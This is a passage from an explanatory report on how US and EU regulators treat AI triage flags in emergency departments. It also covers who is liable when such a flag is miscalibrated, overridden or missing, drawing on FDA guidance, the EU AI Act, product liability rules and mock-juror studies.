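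Small hospitals need to pool their data to measure sensitivity and calibration by group. Joyce and colleagues point to the American College of Radiology, which collects results from certain AI tools at many sites and reports back to each. But a pooled average can hide a hospital where the model fails, as the two Kenyan hospitals illustrate, so a small hospital should compare its flag rate and predictive value with the pool's. If they differ widely, the pooled sensitivity is a poor guide to the hospital's own, and the hospital should keep the flag silent until someone finds out why.

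## What US and EU regulators require

A small hospital that can't test a flag itself relies on what the law requires the vendor to prove. In the United States, those requirements depend on whether the flag is a medical device, because the FDA regulates devices but not all decision-support software. In the European Union, nearly every triage flag will count as a "high-risk" AI system, but the duties for such systems don't start until December 2027 at the earliest.

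### When US law treats a flag as a device

In 2016, Congress took some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must meet all four of these conditions:

1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a signal or pattern from a sensor such as an ECG.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
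3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software*, reissued on January 29, 2026, gives the agency's current interpretation. The guidance isn't binding, but a vendor that ignores it takes a considerable risk.

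The flag for the 61-year-old man with an aortic dissection uses his age, complaint, known illnesses and one set of vital signs. The FDA says that routine vital signs from separate encounters generally don't form a "pattern", so the flag meets the condition on signals, and its inputs are ordinary medical information. It would fail the condition on signals if it read his ECG tracing or CT scan. It would probably also fail if it recalculated his risk every hour while he waited, because the FDA's list of devices includes software that checks hourly heart rate and oxygen readings for deterioration.

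The condition on recommendations is harder to meet. The FDA reads it as excluding software that gives a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive". A message naming a dissection, with an instruction for the nurse to call a doctor, looks much like one.

Independent review is the deciding condition for whether an urgent-evaluation flag is regulated as a device. The FDA holds that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision can't meet this condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation. It adds that urgency makes automation bias worse. Its list of devices includes software that detects a life-threatening condition, such as stroke or sepsis, from a patient's medical information and alerts a professional, which closely matches the definition of an urgent-evaluation flag. On this reading, better on-screen explanations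 would not exempt the flag from device regulation, and the guidance makes no exception for flags that can only raise urgency.

### Risk scores and single recommendations since 2022

The FDA's previous guidance, from 2022, was stricter as written. It treated a risk score for a particular disease as a specific diagnostic output, which made the software a device. Software that offered one recommendation instead of a list of options also counted as a device, even if only one option made medical sense.

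The agency still interprets the law this way, but it now says it won't enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other three conditions. Lawyers call this *enforcement discretion*. The FDA illustrates it with pairs of similar products:

| The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | The FDA keeps its oversight |
|---|---|
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours |
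| Sorts patients with chronic low back pain into conservative care or referral to a surgeon | Recommends care for acute back pain from trauma or another emergency |
| Estimates mortality 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation |

The case of the man with the sore back belongs in the right-hand column of the second row. The first row has wider relevance because it shows that the same model with the same inputs can fall on either side of the regulatory line, depending on how far ahead the model predicts.

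The guidance doesn't say where the line falls between 24 hours and the indefinite future. A vendor probably couldn't change how the FDA treats a triage flag by relabeling a 24-hour risk as a 30-day risk. The FDA looks at what the software is intended for, and software that reorders patients in a waiting room supports an urgent decision whatever period its estimate covers.

A list of possible diagnoses is another borderline case. The FDA would not regulate software that suggests diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values for a professional to review, even if it suggests only one because the alternatives are highly improbable. A list that gives the man a 70% chance of a strained muscle and an 8% chance of a dissection contains the number a flag would use, but nobody gets an alert, so the nurse has to notice the 8% herself. If the vendor marketed the list for use in triage, the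 rule on time-critical decisions would presumably apply to it too.

Lawyers disagree about how much the FDA's 2026 guidance changes its treatment of time-critical software. In 2022, the FDA placed its restriction on such software under the condition on recommendations, and critics objected that the statute contains no such restriction. The 2026 guidance moves the restriction to the condition on independent review. The law firm Covington concludes that the agency's overall approach to time-critical software stays the same, and notes that the FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical". The firm Polsinelli, writing in the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), sees a general softening. In its reading, the agency will now weigh urgency alongside the degree of automation, which leaves time-critical software at "higher risk" of being a device.

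The guidance states that software for time-sensitive decisions fails the independent-review condition, but it later lists urgency among the factors the FDA considers. Polsinelli had also noticed a sentence that tied urgency to the condition on recommendations, and suspected it had been left in by mistake. The FDA deleted such references on January 29.

For triage flags, Covington's reading is the safer one. In a March FDA presentation, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, Faruq and Deoras (2026) state that the 24-hour cardiovascular prediction does not meet the independent-review criterion. They also give the sepsis alarm as an example of a device. A vendor could still argue in court that a nurse has time to check a short list of reasons, but that argument would go against the FDA's own example.

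Software that advises patients directly can't use the exemption, because the statute covers only recommendations to professionals. This matters for services like ChatGPT Health. The FDA says it will apply its existing policies to such software, and in some of those policies it promises not to enforce device rules for low-risk products. Covington points out that the new guidance doesn't settle when a symptom checker counts as a regulated device.

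### Getting a flag authorised

A vendor can still sell a flag that fails the four conditions, but it must follow the device rules. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. For most class II devices, the vendor shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The first device of a new kind goes through a separate review, called De Novo, in which the FDA also sets the requirements for later devices of that kind.

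The FDA has an established route for imaging triage software. In 2018, it authorised Viz.ai's software for blocked brain arteries and created a class II category for radiological triage software, set out in section 892.2080 of its device regulations. The vendor must describe the algorithm, report its standalone accuracy and show that it triages effectively, for example by getting suspicious scans reviewed sooner. The test set must include enough cases from each important patient group to estimate performance in that group.

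There is less precedent for sepsis. In April 2024, the FDA authorised the Sepsis ImmunoScore, made by Prenosis, which combines laboratory results and vital signs into a risk score. It is for patients whose doctors have already ordered a blood culture because they suspect sepsis. A triage flag has to work before anyone suspects sepsis, so this authorisation is weak evidence of whether one would succeed. The FDA has also cleared software that checks an ECG for signs of a weakly pumping heart, including a product from Anumana in 2023, but such software isn't designed to prioritise patients in a waiting room.

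The four conditions concern what the software does, and the guidance does not exempt hospitals that write their own software or companies that build a model into a record system. Yet Epic's first sepsis model reached hundreds of hospitals without FDA authorisation. The agency has concentrated on companies that sell devices, so a hospital's own flag may get less scrutiny than a commercial one, even though a missed dissection is equally dangerous whichever flag misses it.

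### Federal rules on transparency and discrimination

Two other federal rules cover decision-support tools whether or not they are devices. The first applies to companies that sell certified electronic health records. From January 2025, it required those that supply a predictive model to tell hospitals how they developed it, what data they used and how they tested its validity and fairness. Hospitals need this sort of information before a silent trial. In December 2025, however, the health department proposed dropping the requirement as part of a wider deregulation, so hospitals would do better to require the same information in their contracts.

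A second requirement comes from the non-discrimination section of the Affordable Care Act. Under a 2024 rule that took effect for these tools in May 2025, hospitals that receive federal money must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The rule sets no statistical test, so its wording could be used to defend or to challenge a flag that is equally well calibrated for two groups but misses more cases in one of them. Separate thresholds for different races would be especially hard to defend, because the hospital would be openly treating patients with the same risk differently by race.

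### Triage on the EU's high-risk list

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside body's assessment before sale. A system is also high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III. Point 5(d) of that annex covers emergency calls, the dispatch of emergency services and "emergency healthcare patient triage systems".

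The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify software that emergency departments use to prioritise patients as high-risk under point 5(d), even if it performs no clinical assessment or diagnosis. A chatbot that judges how urgently someone in a mental health crisis needs help is also high-risk. Point 5(d) is clumsily worded, and the guidelines follow it so literally that they refer to AI systems that "dispatch" triage systems.

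A triage system is still high-risk when a nurse makes the final decision. The Commission reasons that human involvement can't change what a system is for. One of its examples is software that listens to emergency calls waiting in a queue and alerts the call-taker to the life-threatening ones. That software is high-risk even though the call-taker decides what to do. Under US law, by contrast, a professional's ability to review the recommendation can take software out of regulation altogether.

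The AI Act does let a vendor exempt a listed system that does only a narrow procedural or preparatory job. A triage flag would struggle to qualify:

- The Commission says that a system producing a specific recommendation or evaluation of a case plays a decisive role, so its work isn't preparatory.
- No exemption is available for *profiling*, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Health is among the Commission's examples, and a predicted risk of dissection is a prediction about one person's health.

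The Commission would exempt a display that shows rescuers casualties' locations and body temperatures, as long as it doesn't evaluate them for priority. By the same logic, a screen that collects a patient's vital signs in one place might be exempt, but software that compares a predicted risk with a threshold is evaluating the patient and isn't exempt. Software that estimates patients' recovery times for managing beds falls outside point 5(d) altogether. A model that predicts hospital admission could therefore be unlisted when it helps managers plan beds and high-risk when it helps a nurse choose between levels 3 and 4, as the Yale tool did.

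These guidelines are a draft and won't bind the courts. The consultation closed on July 23, and the Commission has said it will adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* quotes a lawyer who says the draft seems broad because it doesn't name any types of device.

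### Flags that are also medical devices

Most urgent-evaluation flags predict a particular illness, so they are medical devices under EU law as well. EU device rules generally put software that informs diagnosis in class IIa or higher. MDCG (2025), guidance from the EU's group of national device authorities, confirms that AI devices in those classes are high-risk under the product route because an outside body has to assess them. Devices that a hospital makes for its own use are not high-risk under that route.

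That seems to exempt hospital-built flags, but under the Commission's draft, a system within point 5(d) is still high-risk through the list if the product route doesn't apply. Elsewhere, the draft refers only to triage systems that "do not constitute medical devices", which would leave a hospital-built device in neither category. The final version should resolve this inconsistency.

The classification also affects when the duties begin:

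| Type of flag | Why it is high-risk | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial flag that is a class IIa or higher device | Product route | August 2, 2028 |
| Software that orders patients without clinical assessment | Annex III list | December 2, 2027 |
| Device a hospital builds for its own patients | Annex III list, on the broader reading of the draft | December 2, 2027 |

If this reading is right, the rules will apply to a hospital's own flag eight months before they apply to a commercial flag that does the same job. The earlier date might also apply to the commercial flag, because it is a device and its use is on the list of high-risk uses. The draft says such systems are "also" high-risk under the product route but does not specify which date applies to them.

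### The delay to 2027 and 2028

The original deadlines were August 2026 for listed uses and August 2027 for regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up the national authorities that will enforce the rules. The Commission had wanted the duties to start only once it had confirmed that the standards were ready, but Parliament and the member states' governments insisted on fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Parliament passed the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

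A flag that is already on the market when its deadline arrives doesn't have to comply until its design changes significantly. If the vendor has sold one unit of that type and model by then, it may keep selling identical copies. Vendors and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if the design hasn't changed. This requirement may cover many public hospitals.

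If an intercept update counted as a significant design change, vendors would have an incentive to leave a drifting model uncorrected, because correcting it would trigger the full set of duties. An update that only restores calibration arguably should not count, but a vendor would want written confirmation of that before changing the model.

### What the AI Act asks of vendors and hospitals

The vendor has most of the duties. Article 9 requires it to manage risks throughout the system's life and to test the system against predefined metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" suited to its purpose. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, and the vendor must state the accuracy figures in the instructions. Article 14 requires the vendor to design the system so that people can oversee it, which includes being able to override it and staying aware of automation bias. Awareness of this bias may not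 help much, since even physicians trained in AI did worse with flawed advice.

The hospital is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system. Article 26 requires it to follow the vendor's instructions, monitor how the flag works, keep its logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee it. If the hospital has reason to think that the flag is dangerous, it must stop using the flag and tell the vendor. If the system is on the Annex III list, the hospital must also tell patients that it is using AI to help make decisions about them. The hospital must already support its staff's understanding of AI, whichever AI system it uses, though since July 2026 the law has made clear that it needn't guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

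Medical device law already imposes some of the same duties as the AI Act, so device makers complain of double regulation. Parliament had proposed moving all regulated products out of the AI Act's main requirements and into their own sector's laws, but the final text did this only for machinery. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* says the framework for medical devices "remains a dual one". As a compromise, the Commission must specify by August 2, 2027 which AI Act duties it will limit because device law gives equal protection. It can limit vendors' duties on risk, accuracy and oversight, but not hospitals' duties under Article 26.

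The 2026 regulation also allows vendors and hospitals to process sensitive data such as ethnicity when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, with safeguards that include deleting the data afterwards. This gives hospitals a clearer legal basis for drawing separate calibration curves for ethnic groups. The regulation states that hospitals have no obligation to do so.

### Whether either regime requires calibration at the threshold

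In the second hospital example, the condition is half as common as in the model's training data, so a displayed 5% means a real risk of about 2.5%. Neither the US nor the EU rules expressly require anyone to detect this error.

In the United States, a vendor that wants to stay outside device regulation should describe its model's validation in enough detail for a professional to judge how well the model would work for their own patients. The FDA mentions groups in which performance is untested or highly variable, and wants the software to point out missing inputs, but it does not ask for calibration. The device rules for imaging triage require evidence of accuracy and effective triage, which a vendor can supply with a sensitivity and a specificity at its own setting. That is reasonable for software that only sorts scans into suspicious and unsuspicious, but it is not enough for a flag whose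 threshold comes from a cost ratio, because both figures would be the same at the second hospital. An FDA reviewer may ask for more in a particular case, but a hospital can't assume that one did.

The EU's wording is more open to interpretation. If a flag is meant to go off at a 5% risk, a test is poorly suited to that purpose if it doesn't check whether about 5% of patients given that risk have the predicted outcome. An authority could therefore read a calibration requirement into Article 9 or Article 15. A vendor could reply that neither article mentions calibration and that it declared AUC as its measure of accuracy.

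Technical standards could settle the argument, because the law presumes that a system complies if it meets them. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed their deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard, on quality management, and are still working on the others. A requirement for calibration near the threshold is more likely to get into those standards than into the Act.

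Even a good test by the vendor may not cover the threshold that a hospital uses. Lowering the threshold from 5% to 3% flagged far more of the Korean patients, so evidence gathered at 5% would have been a poor guide to performance at 3%. European law requires hospitals to follow the vendor's instructions, and a hospital that substantially modifies a system takes on the vendor's duties. A cautious hospital may therefore keep the default threshold even when its own cost ratio supports a different one. Vendors could avoid this by stating a permitted range in the instructions and reporting calibration across that range.

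### Lighter or stricter rules

The FDA's commissioner, Martin Makary, has said the agency wants to "get out of the way" of decision-support tools that doctors find useful. A former commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, worried that the 2022 guidance would lead developers to limit what their products do to avoid costly regulation. For a triage flag, the obvious feature to remove is the alert. The nurse would then have to look for the predicted risk in the record, which would leave the man with the dissection no better off.

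Fixed approvals also work poorly for a model that drifts, because if each recalibration needs new paperwork, vendors will recalibrate less often and errors will last longer. A flag that can only raise urgency is less alarming than software that sends people home, because most of its direct harm comes from longer waits.

The main argument for stricter rules is that the alternatives have worked badly. Nurses can't spot a miscalibrated flag from individual patients, and many hospitals don't check accuracy on their own data. Epic's first sepsis model was already in wide use when outside researchers showed how poorly it ranked patients. A regulator could have exposed this weakness much earlier by asking for predictions made before doctors suspected sepsis.

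A narrower rule might address the second hospital's problem more directly than either side's preferred remedy. A longer review before sale would still rely on other hospitals' patients, and lighter rules would leave the testing to hospitals that often don't do it. The narrower rule could require the vendor to publish calibration around the permitted thresholds and recalculate it with each hospital's data after installation. For a fairly common outcome, a busy department would have enough cases for this within a few months.

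A single emergency department would need decades to collect enough cases of aortic dissection, so regulators would have to accept pooled results from many hospitals. They would then have to decide what a vendor should do about a hospital whose flag rate is very different from the others'.

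## Who is liable when a flag is wrong or missing

Neither US nor EU regulators expressly require anyone to check that a flag is calibrated at its threshold, so a bad flag may first be examined closely in a lawsuit. Courts have little experience with such cases. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, reviewed 803 US court cases and studied 51 decisions on physical injuries linked to software, some of them outside medicine. No lawsuit over an emergency triage or sepsis alert, decided or pending, is publicly known, though claims that settle early rarely leave a published opinion.

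### What a claimant has to prove in the United States

A patient or family who sues must usually show that the defendant owed the patient a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury. Courts have traditionally compared a doctor's or nurse's conduct with what a reasonable practitioner in the same field would do. *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, a set of slides for nurses by Mello, describes a stricter test in the 2024 *Restatement*, an influential summary of US law that courts may adopt. Under that test, providers must give the care that similar providers regard as competent, and "it should be no defense that many other providers render similarly deficient care".

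A hospital is usually liable for the mistakes of the nurses it employs. It can also be liable for its own negligence in choosing or maintaining software. In *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta*, the hospital was accused of harming patients by failing to update the software on a surgical microscope.

The developer is the hardest of the three to sue. Courts have been reluctant to treat software as a product, and most states require the claimant to show that a reasonable, safer design existed, not just that the output was wrong. A rule called preemption also blocks state-law claims over certain devices that the FDA has cleared, but it does not cover a flag the FDA never reviewed. HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* adds that so many parties contribute to an AI-driven decision that it is hard to trace an injury to any one of them.

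A flag may be easier to challenge than most AI outputs because its threshold is a single number, and a claimant can propose a different one. The claimant would still have to show that the alternative was safer overall. In the Korean test data, lowering the threshold from 5% to 3% added about 24 unnecessary flags for each extra patient caught.

The decided case closest to a missing flag is *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (Alabama, 2023). Heart-screening software gave a "normal" result for a young adult whose relatives had been born with heart defects. The physicians followed it, and the patient died weeks later. The court let the claim against the physicians go to trial because they allegedly should have questioned the result or reached the right answer themselves. It dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because the software's licence left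 final decisions to physicians. A similar term in the licence for triage software could leave the hospital and its staff as the only realistic defendants.

Contracts also determine whether the hospital or the developer pays. An *indemnification clause* makes one side cover the other's losses, and a developer's standard terms may require the hospital to cover the developer's. Mello and Guha advise hospitals to use their strong position as buyers to negotiate terms under which developers pay for errors in the model's output and hospitals pay for poor deployment or misuse. A threshold is hard to classify under those terms because the developer's default looks like part of the product, but once a hospital changes it, a resulting miss looks like a deployment error. The contract should therefore state who is responsible for the threshold.

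### A nurse overrides a correct flag

Suppose the software flags the 61-year-old man with the aortic dissection, the nurse dismisses the flag because he had been lifting boxes, and he dies. His family would have to show that a competent triage nurse would have moved him up the queue. The nurse can point out that six in seven flags in the hypothetical department are false. The family can reply that acting on this flag would have required only an early examination, and that the hospital chose a 5% threshold because it was willing to examine many people unnecessarily.

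The family could argue that the hospital let useless flags accumulate until staff stopped reading them, or never said who had to respond. The developer has a good defence because the flag was right. A claim against it would probably have to concern the display, as in *Lowe v. Cerner*, where a court upheld a claim that a defective interface led doctors to believe they had scheduled medication when they hadn't.

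Causation may be the family's biggest problem, because a US claimant usually has to show that the mistake more likely than not caused the death. In the model by Thokala and colleagues, 50 in 100 patients with the more dangerous form of the disease die within two months if doctors miss it, compared with 20 if they find it and operate promptly. Diagnosis and prompt surgery would therefore have saved about 30 of the 50 who die after a miss, or 60%. But the nurse's override deprived the man of an examination, which might not have found the dissection. If doctors would have found it in only half of such patients, the chance that accepting the flag would have saved him falls to 30%. The claim would then fail, except in states that compensate for a lost chance of survival.

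### A doctor follows a wrong flag

Most false flags lead to an examination that finds nothing, and a patient who was not injured has no claim. But if the doctor orders a scan and the patient has a severe reaction to the injected dye, a claim against the doctor would have to show that a competent doctor who examined the patient would not have ordered the scan. The patient might also claim that the hospital was at fault for requiring a scan after every flag, or for ignoring its own evidence that the flags had become much less accurate.

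To win a claim against the developer, a patient would need the records of hundreds of other flagged patients, because one false alarm doesn't show that the predicted risk was wrong.

The stakes are higher when the software recommends a lower level of urgency and the doctor accepts it. *Sampson* suggests that following the software won't be a complete defence.

Patients whom a false flag pushes down the queue have almost no chance of compensation. In the one-doctor example, flagging 10% of patients adds 4.5 minutes to everyone else's average wait, and nobody could prove that those minutes caused a particular death.

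### No flag appears and a sick patient waits

Mello gives nurses a hypothetical case of a missing flag. A hospital uses VitalSign, a tool that checks 60 items in each patient's record every 15 minutes and alerts the nurse when the predicted risk of sepsis reaches 25%. Before VitalSign, nurses screened every patient at the start of each shift by observation and with a simpler, less accurate calculator. Mr. Park, who is recovering from surgery, has unusual baseline vital signs. VitalSign sends no alert, his nurse notices too late that he is deteriorating, and he dies of sepsis.

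The nurse's liability depends on whether a competent nurse would have watched the patient more closely. A clinician may have good reason to worry about a patient the software rates as safe. Kusterbeck quotes a specialist, Gorelick, who says an early sepsis patient with borderline vital signs "may just not look right" to an experienced emergency doctor.

The hospital seems more likely than the nurse to be held liable if it let VitalSign replace the old screening, or never told nurses which patients the tool was likely to miss. A plaintiff could also use the threshold against the hospital. If the predicted risks are calibrated, a 25% alert threshold implies that a missed case of sepsis is only three times as bad as an unnecessary alert, and the hospital would have to explain why that was reasonable.

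The developer can argue that VitalSign was better than the method it replaced. Even a flag that works as intended misses some patients, 40 of the 200 in the hypothetical department. Mello also asks whether the injury would have happened without the error. If the nurse would also have missed Mr. Park without the software, the missing flag left him no worse off. If she had stopped screening because she trusted the software, he was worse off, but that is a stronger argument against the hospital than against the developer.

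### A hospital never tested its threshold

If a hospital flags patients at a predicted risk of 5% and its model reports half the true risk, a patient whose true risk is 8% will score about 4% and get no flag. The nurse saw no warning, so the claim against her is weak unless the patient looked ill.

A plaintiff could argue that a competent hospital would have tested the flag before using it. In the 2023 survey, 61% of US hospitals that used predictive models had checked accuracy on their own data. If a court applied the *Restatement*'s reasoning to hospitals, a hospital that skipped this check could not excuse itself by showing that others had skipped it too.

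The claimant must also show that a test of the flag would have revealed the error in time, which depends on how common the condition is. A busy department could detect a twofold error within months for a fairly common condition, but would need decades for aortic dissection. If a test could not have found the error in time, skipping it probably didn't cause the death, though the hospital might still have to explain why it relied on the flag without pooled data from elsewhere.

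The developer will probably argue, as Epic did after the Michigan study, that each health system has to tune the model itself. This defence is weaker if the developer supplied a default threshold without explaining how it was chosen or for which patients.

### Mock jurors and radiologists

A study published in 2025 by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues provides some experimental evidence on how jurors would treat a clinician who disagrees with AI. According to 2 Minute Medicine, 1,334 US adults judged invented malpractice cases. In one case, a radiologist missed a brain bleed on a CT scan and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. The researchers varied whether the AI had found the abnormality.

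*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that when the AI had found an abnormality the doctor missed, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient in the brain case and 78.7% in the cancer case. In both cases, fewer participants sided with the patient when the AI had also missed the abnormality. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein says that missing something AI correctly finds could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

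Participants were more lenient when they learned the AI's error rates. These were the *false discovery rate*, the share of positive results that are wrong, and the *false omission rate*, the share of negative results that are wrong. The flag in the hypothetical department would have a false discovery rate of 86%, which would help a nurse who overrode a flag, and a false omission rate of about 0.5%, which would help a nurse who relied on the absence of one.

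A follow-up experiment, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, tested whether the radiologist's way of working mattered. Its 282 participants read about a similar error. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist had reviewed the scan once, compared with 53% when there had been two reviews. If the groups were of equal size, the true difference is probably between 11 and 33 percentage points. At triage, the closest equivalent to two reviews is for a nurse to choose a level before seeing the flag and reconsider it afterward. That order also limits automation bias.

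The results apply only partly to triage. Jurors can be shown a missed bleed on a scan, whereas a triage flag often rests on ordinary vital signs and a predicted risk far below 50%. That should make an override easier to defend. However, moving a patient up the queue is quick and easy, so jurors may have less sympathy for a nurse who refused. Reading about an invented case is also very different from sitting through a trial with expert witnesses and deliberation, so the direction of the measured effects is more reliable than their size.

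If clinicians expect juries to punish them for disagreeing with triage software, they will tend to follow it even when they doubt it. Following it despite doubts is most dangerous when the software recommends less urgency.

### The EU's new product liability rules

It will soon be easier for European patients to hold a flag's developer liable. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of negligence, and it counts software as a product however it is supplied. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, the directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service from December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Flags sold earlier stay under the 1985 rules, but a substantial modification, including one made by a software update, can bring them under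 the new ones. National law still governs claims that a doctor or hospital was negligent.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. If a product is meant to prevent harm, as a smoke alarm is, a court must consider any failure to prevent that harm. A missing flag resembles a smoke alarm that fails to sound, but a flag with 80% sensitivity misses one in five urgent cases even when it works as intended. A court would have to decide how many misses the public should expect. The vendor can't avoid liability just by putting a warning in the manual, because a warning doesn't make a defective product safe. Courts also consider foreseeable mistakes by users, which might include a hurried nurse taking the lack of a flag as reassurance.

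The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the rules make this easier. Once the claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. For a flag, that could include calibration data and the reasons for the default threshold. Courts should presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose required evidence, if the product obviously malfunctions, or if it breaks mandatory safety rules, for example by lacking the legally required means of logging. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. Machine learning is a listed source of such complexity. The defendant can contest all of these points.

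The directive would change several of the outcomes above. Neither a licence like the one in *Sampson* nor a clinician's contributing mistake could limit the manufacturer's liability to the patient. A hospital that builds a flag for its own use seems to count as a manufacturer, even if public funds pay for its services. A hospital that substantially modifies a vendor's flag may count as one too. Moving the threshold within a range the vendor had planned for should not count as a substantial modification, but moving it far outside that range could if it raises the level of risk.

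Liability is less clear for drift, when a model becomes inaccurate because the patients have changed, without any update. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if it came from software the manufacturer still controls. Drift fits neither the rule nor the exception well. The directive's recitals on missing updates deal mainly with cybersecurity, and they state that the directive creates no duty to supply updates.

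### Who should answer for the threshold

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, argues that clinicians are blamed for decisions made elsewhere. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that in November 2026 the AMA called for laws to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. The AMA wants hospitals, insurers and vendors to be responsible when clinicians are required to use a particular product and it leads to harm. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that an AMA framework published in October also targets vendors' indemnification clauses.

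A nurse using a triage flag didn't choose its threshold, can't see when it is miscalibrated and may have only minutes with each patient. Researchers at Johns Hopkins wrote in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 that "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator" because people think the operator is in control. They noted that people consistently viewed physicians as more liable than vendors, health systems or regulators.

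Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how AI systems perform, because buyers have trouble finding flaws in opaque systems. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, opposes monitoring requirements that ignore a product's actual risk. Martin Hilbert, who studies algorithms at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts are already concluding that companies are responsible for the AI they design, train and deploy.

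The AMA is right that clinicians should not be responsible for a threshold someone else set. But if the law shields physicians while licences and product liability doctrine protect developers, a patient like the one in *Sampson* might have nobody to sue. A shield limited to physicians would also leave out the triage nurse, who usually sees the flag. It would be fairer to hold each party responsible for what it controls. The developer would be responsible for the model and its stated performance, the hospital for the threshold, testing and staffing, and the clinician for what they could see and do at the time. A nurse who ignores a grey, sweating patient because no flag appeared would still be at fault.

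### Records that make an inquiry possible

Nobody can divide responsibility this way without knowing what happened. Mello advises keeping a tool's inputs, outputs and version, and the reasons why staff accepted or rejected a recommendation. For a flag, the threshold and the times matter as well:

| Record | What it can establish |
|---|---|
| Predicted risk of every patient, flagged or not | Whether a missed patient was just below the threshold or far from it |
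| Data the model received, and when | Whether a late or wrong vital sign changed the estimate |
| Threshold in force, who approved it and why | Whether the hospital chose the threshold or inherited a default |
| Model version and latest recalibration | Whether an update changed the result |
| Times when the message was sent and opened, and when a doctor saw the patient | Whether the delay came from the software, the staff or a full department |
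| Nurse's level before and after the flag, with reasons for any override | Whether the nurse made an independent judgement |

The first row is easy to neglect because many alert logs record only the alerts. If the man with the dissection got no flag, the model may have estimated his risk at 4.8%, or returned no estimate because it never received his blood pressure. It may also have estimated 8% and sent a message that never reached the screen. The nurse would have seen no flag in all three cases, but the first raises questions about the model and the threshold, while the other two raise questions about the hospital's systems or the vendor's software.

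The EU's AI Act will require hospitals to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, which is too short for liability claims. Under the new directive, a manufacturer can be liable for ten years after a product goes on the market, so a hospital should keep these records for as long as a patient could still bring a claim. It should also keep a working copy of each model version, because a stored score doesn't show what a different threshold or a corrected input would have done for that patient.
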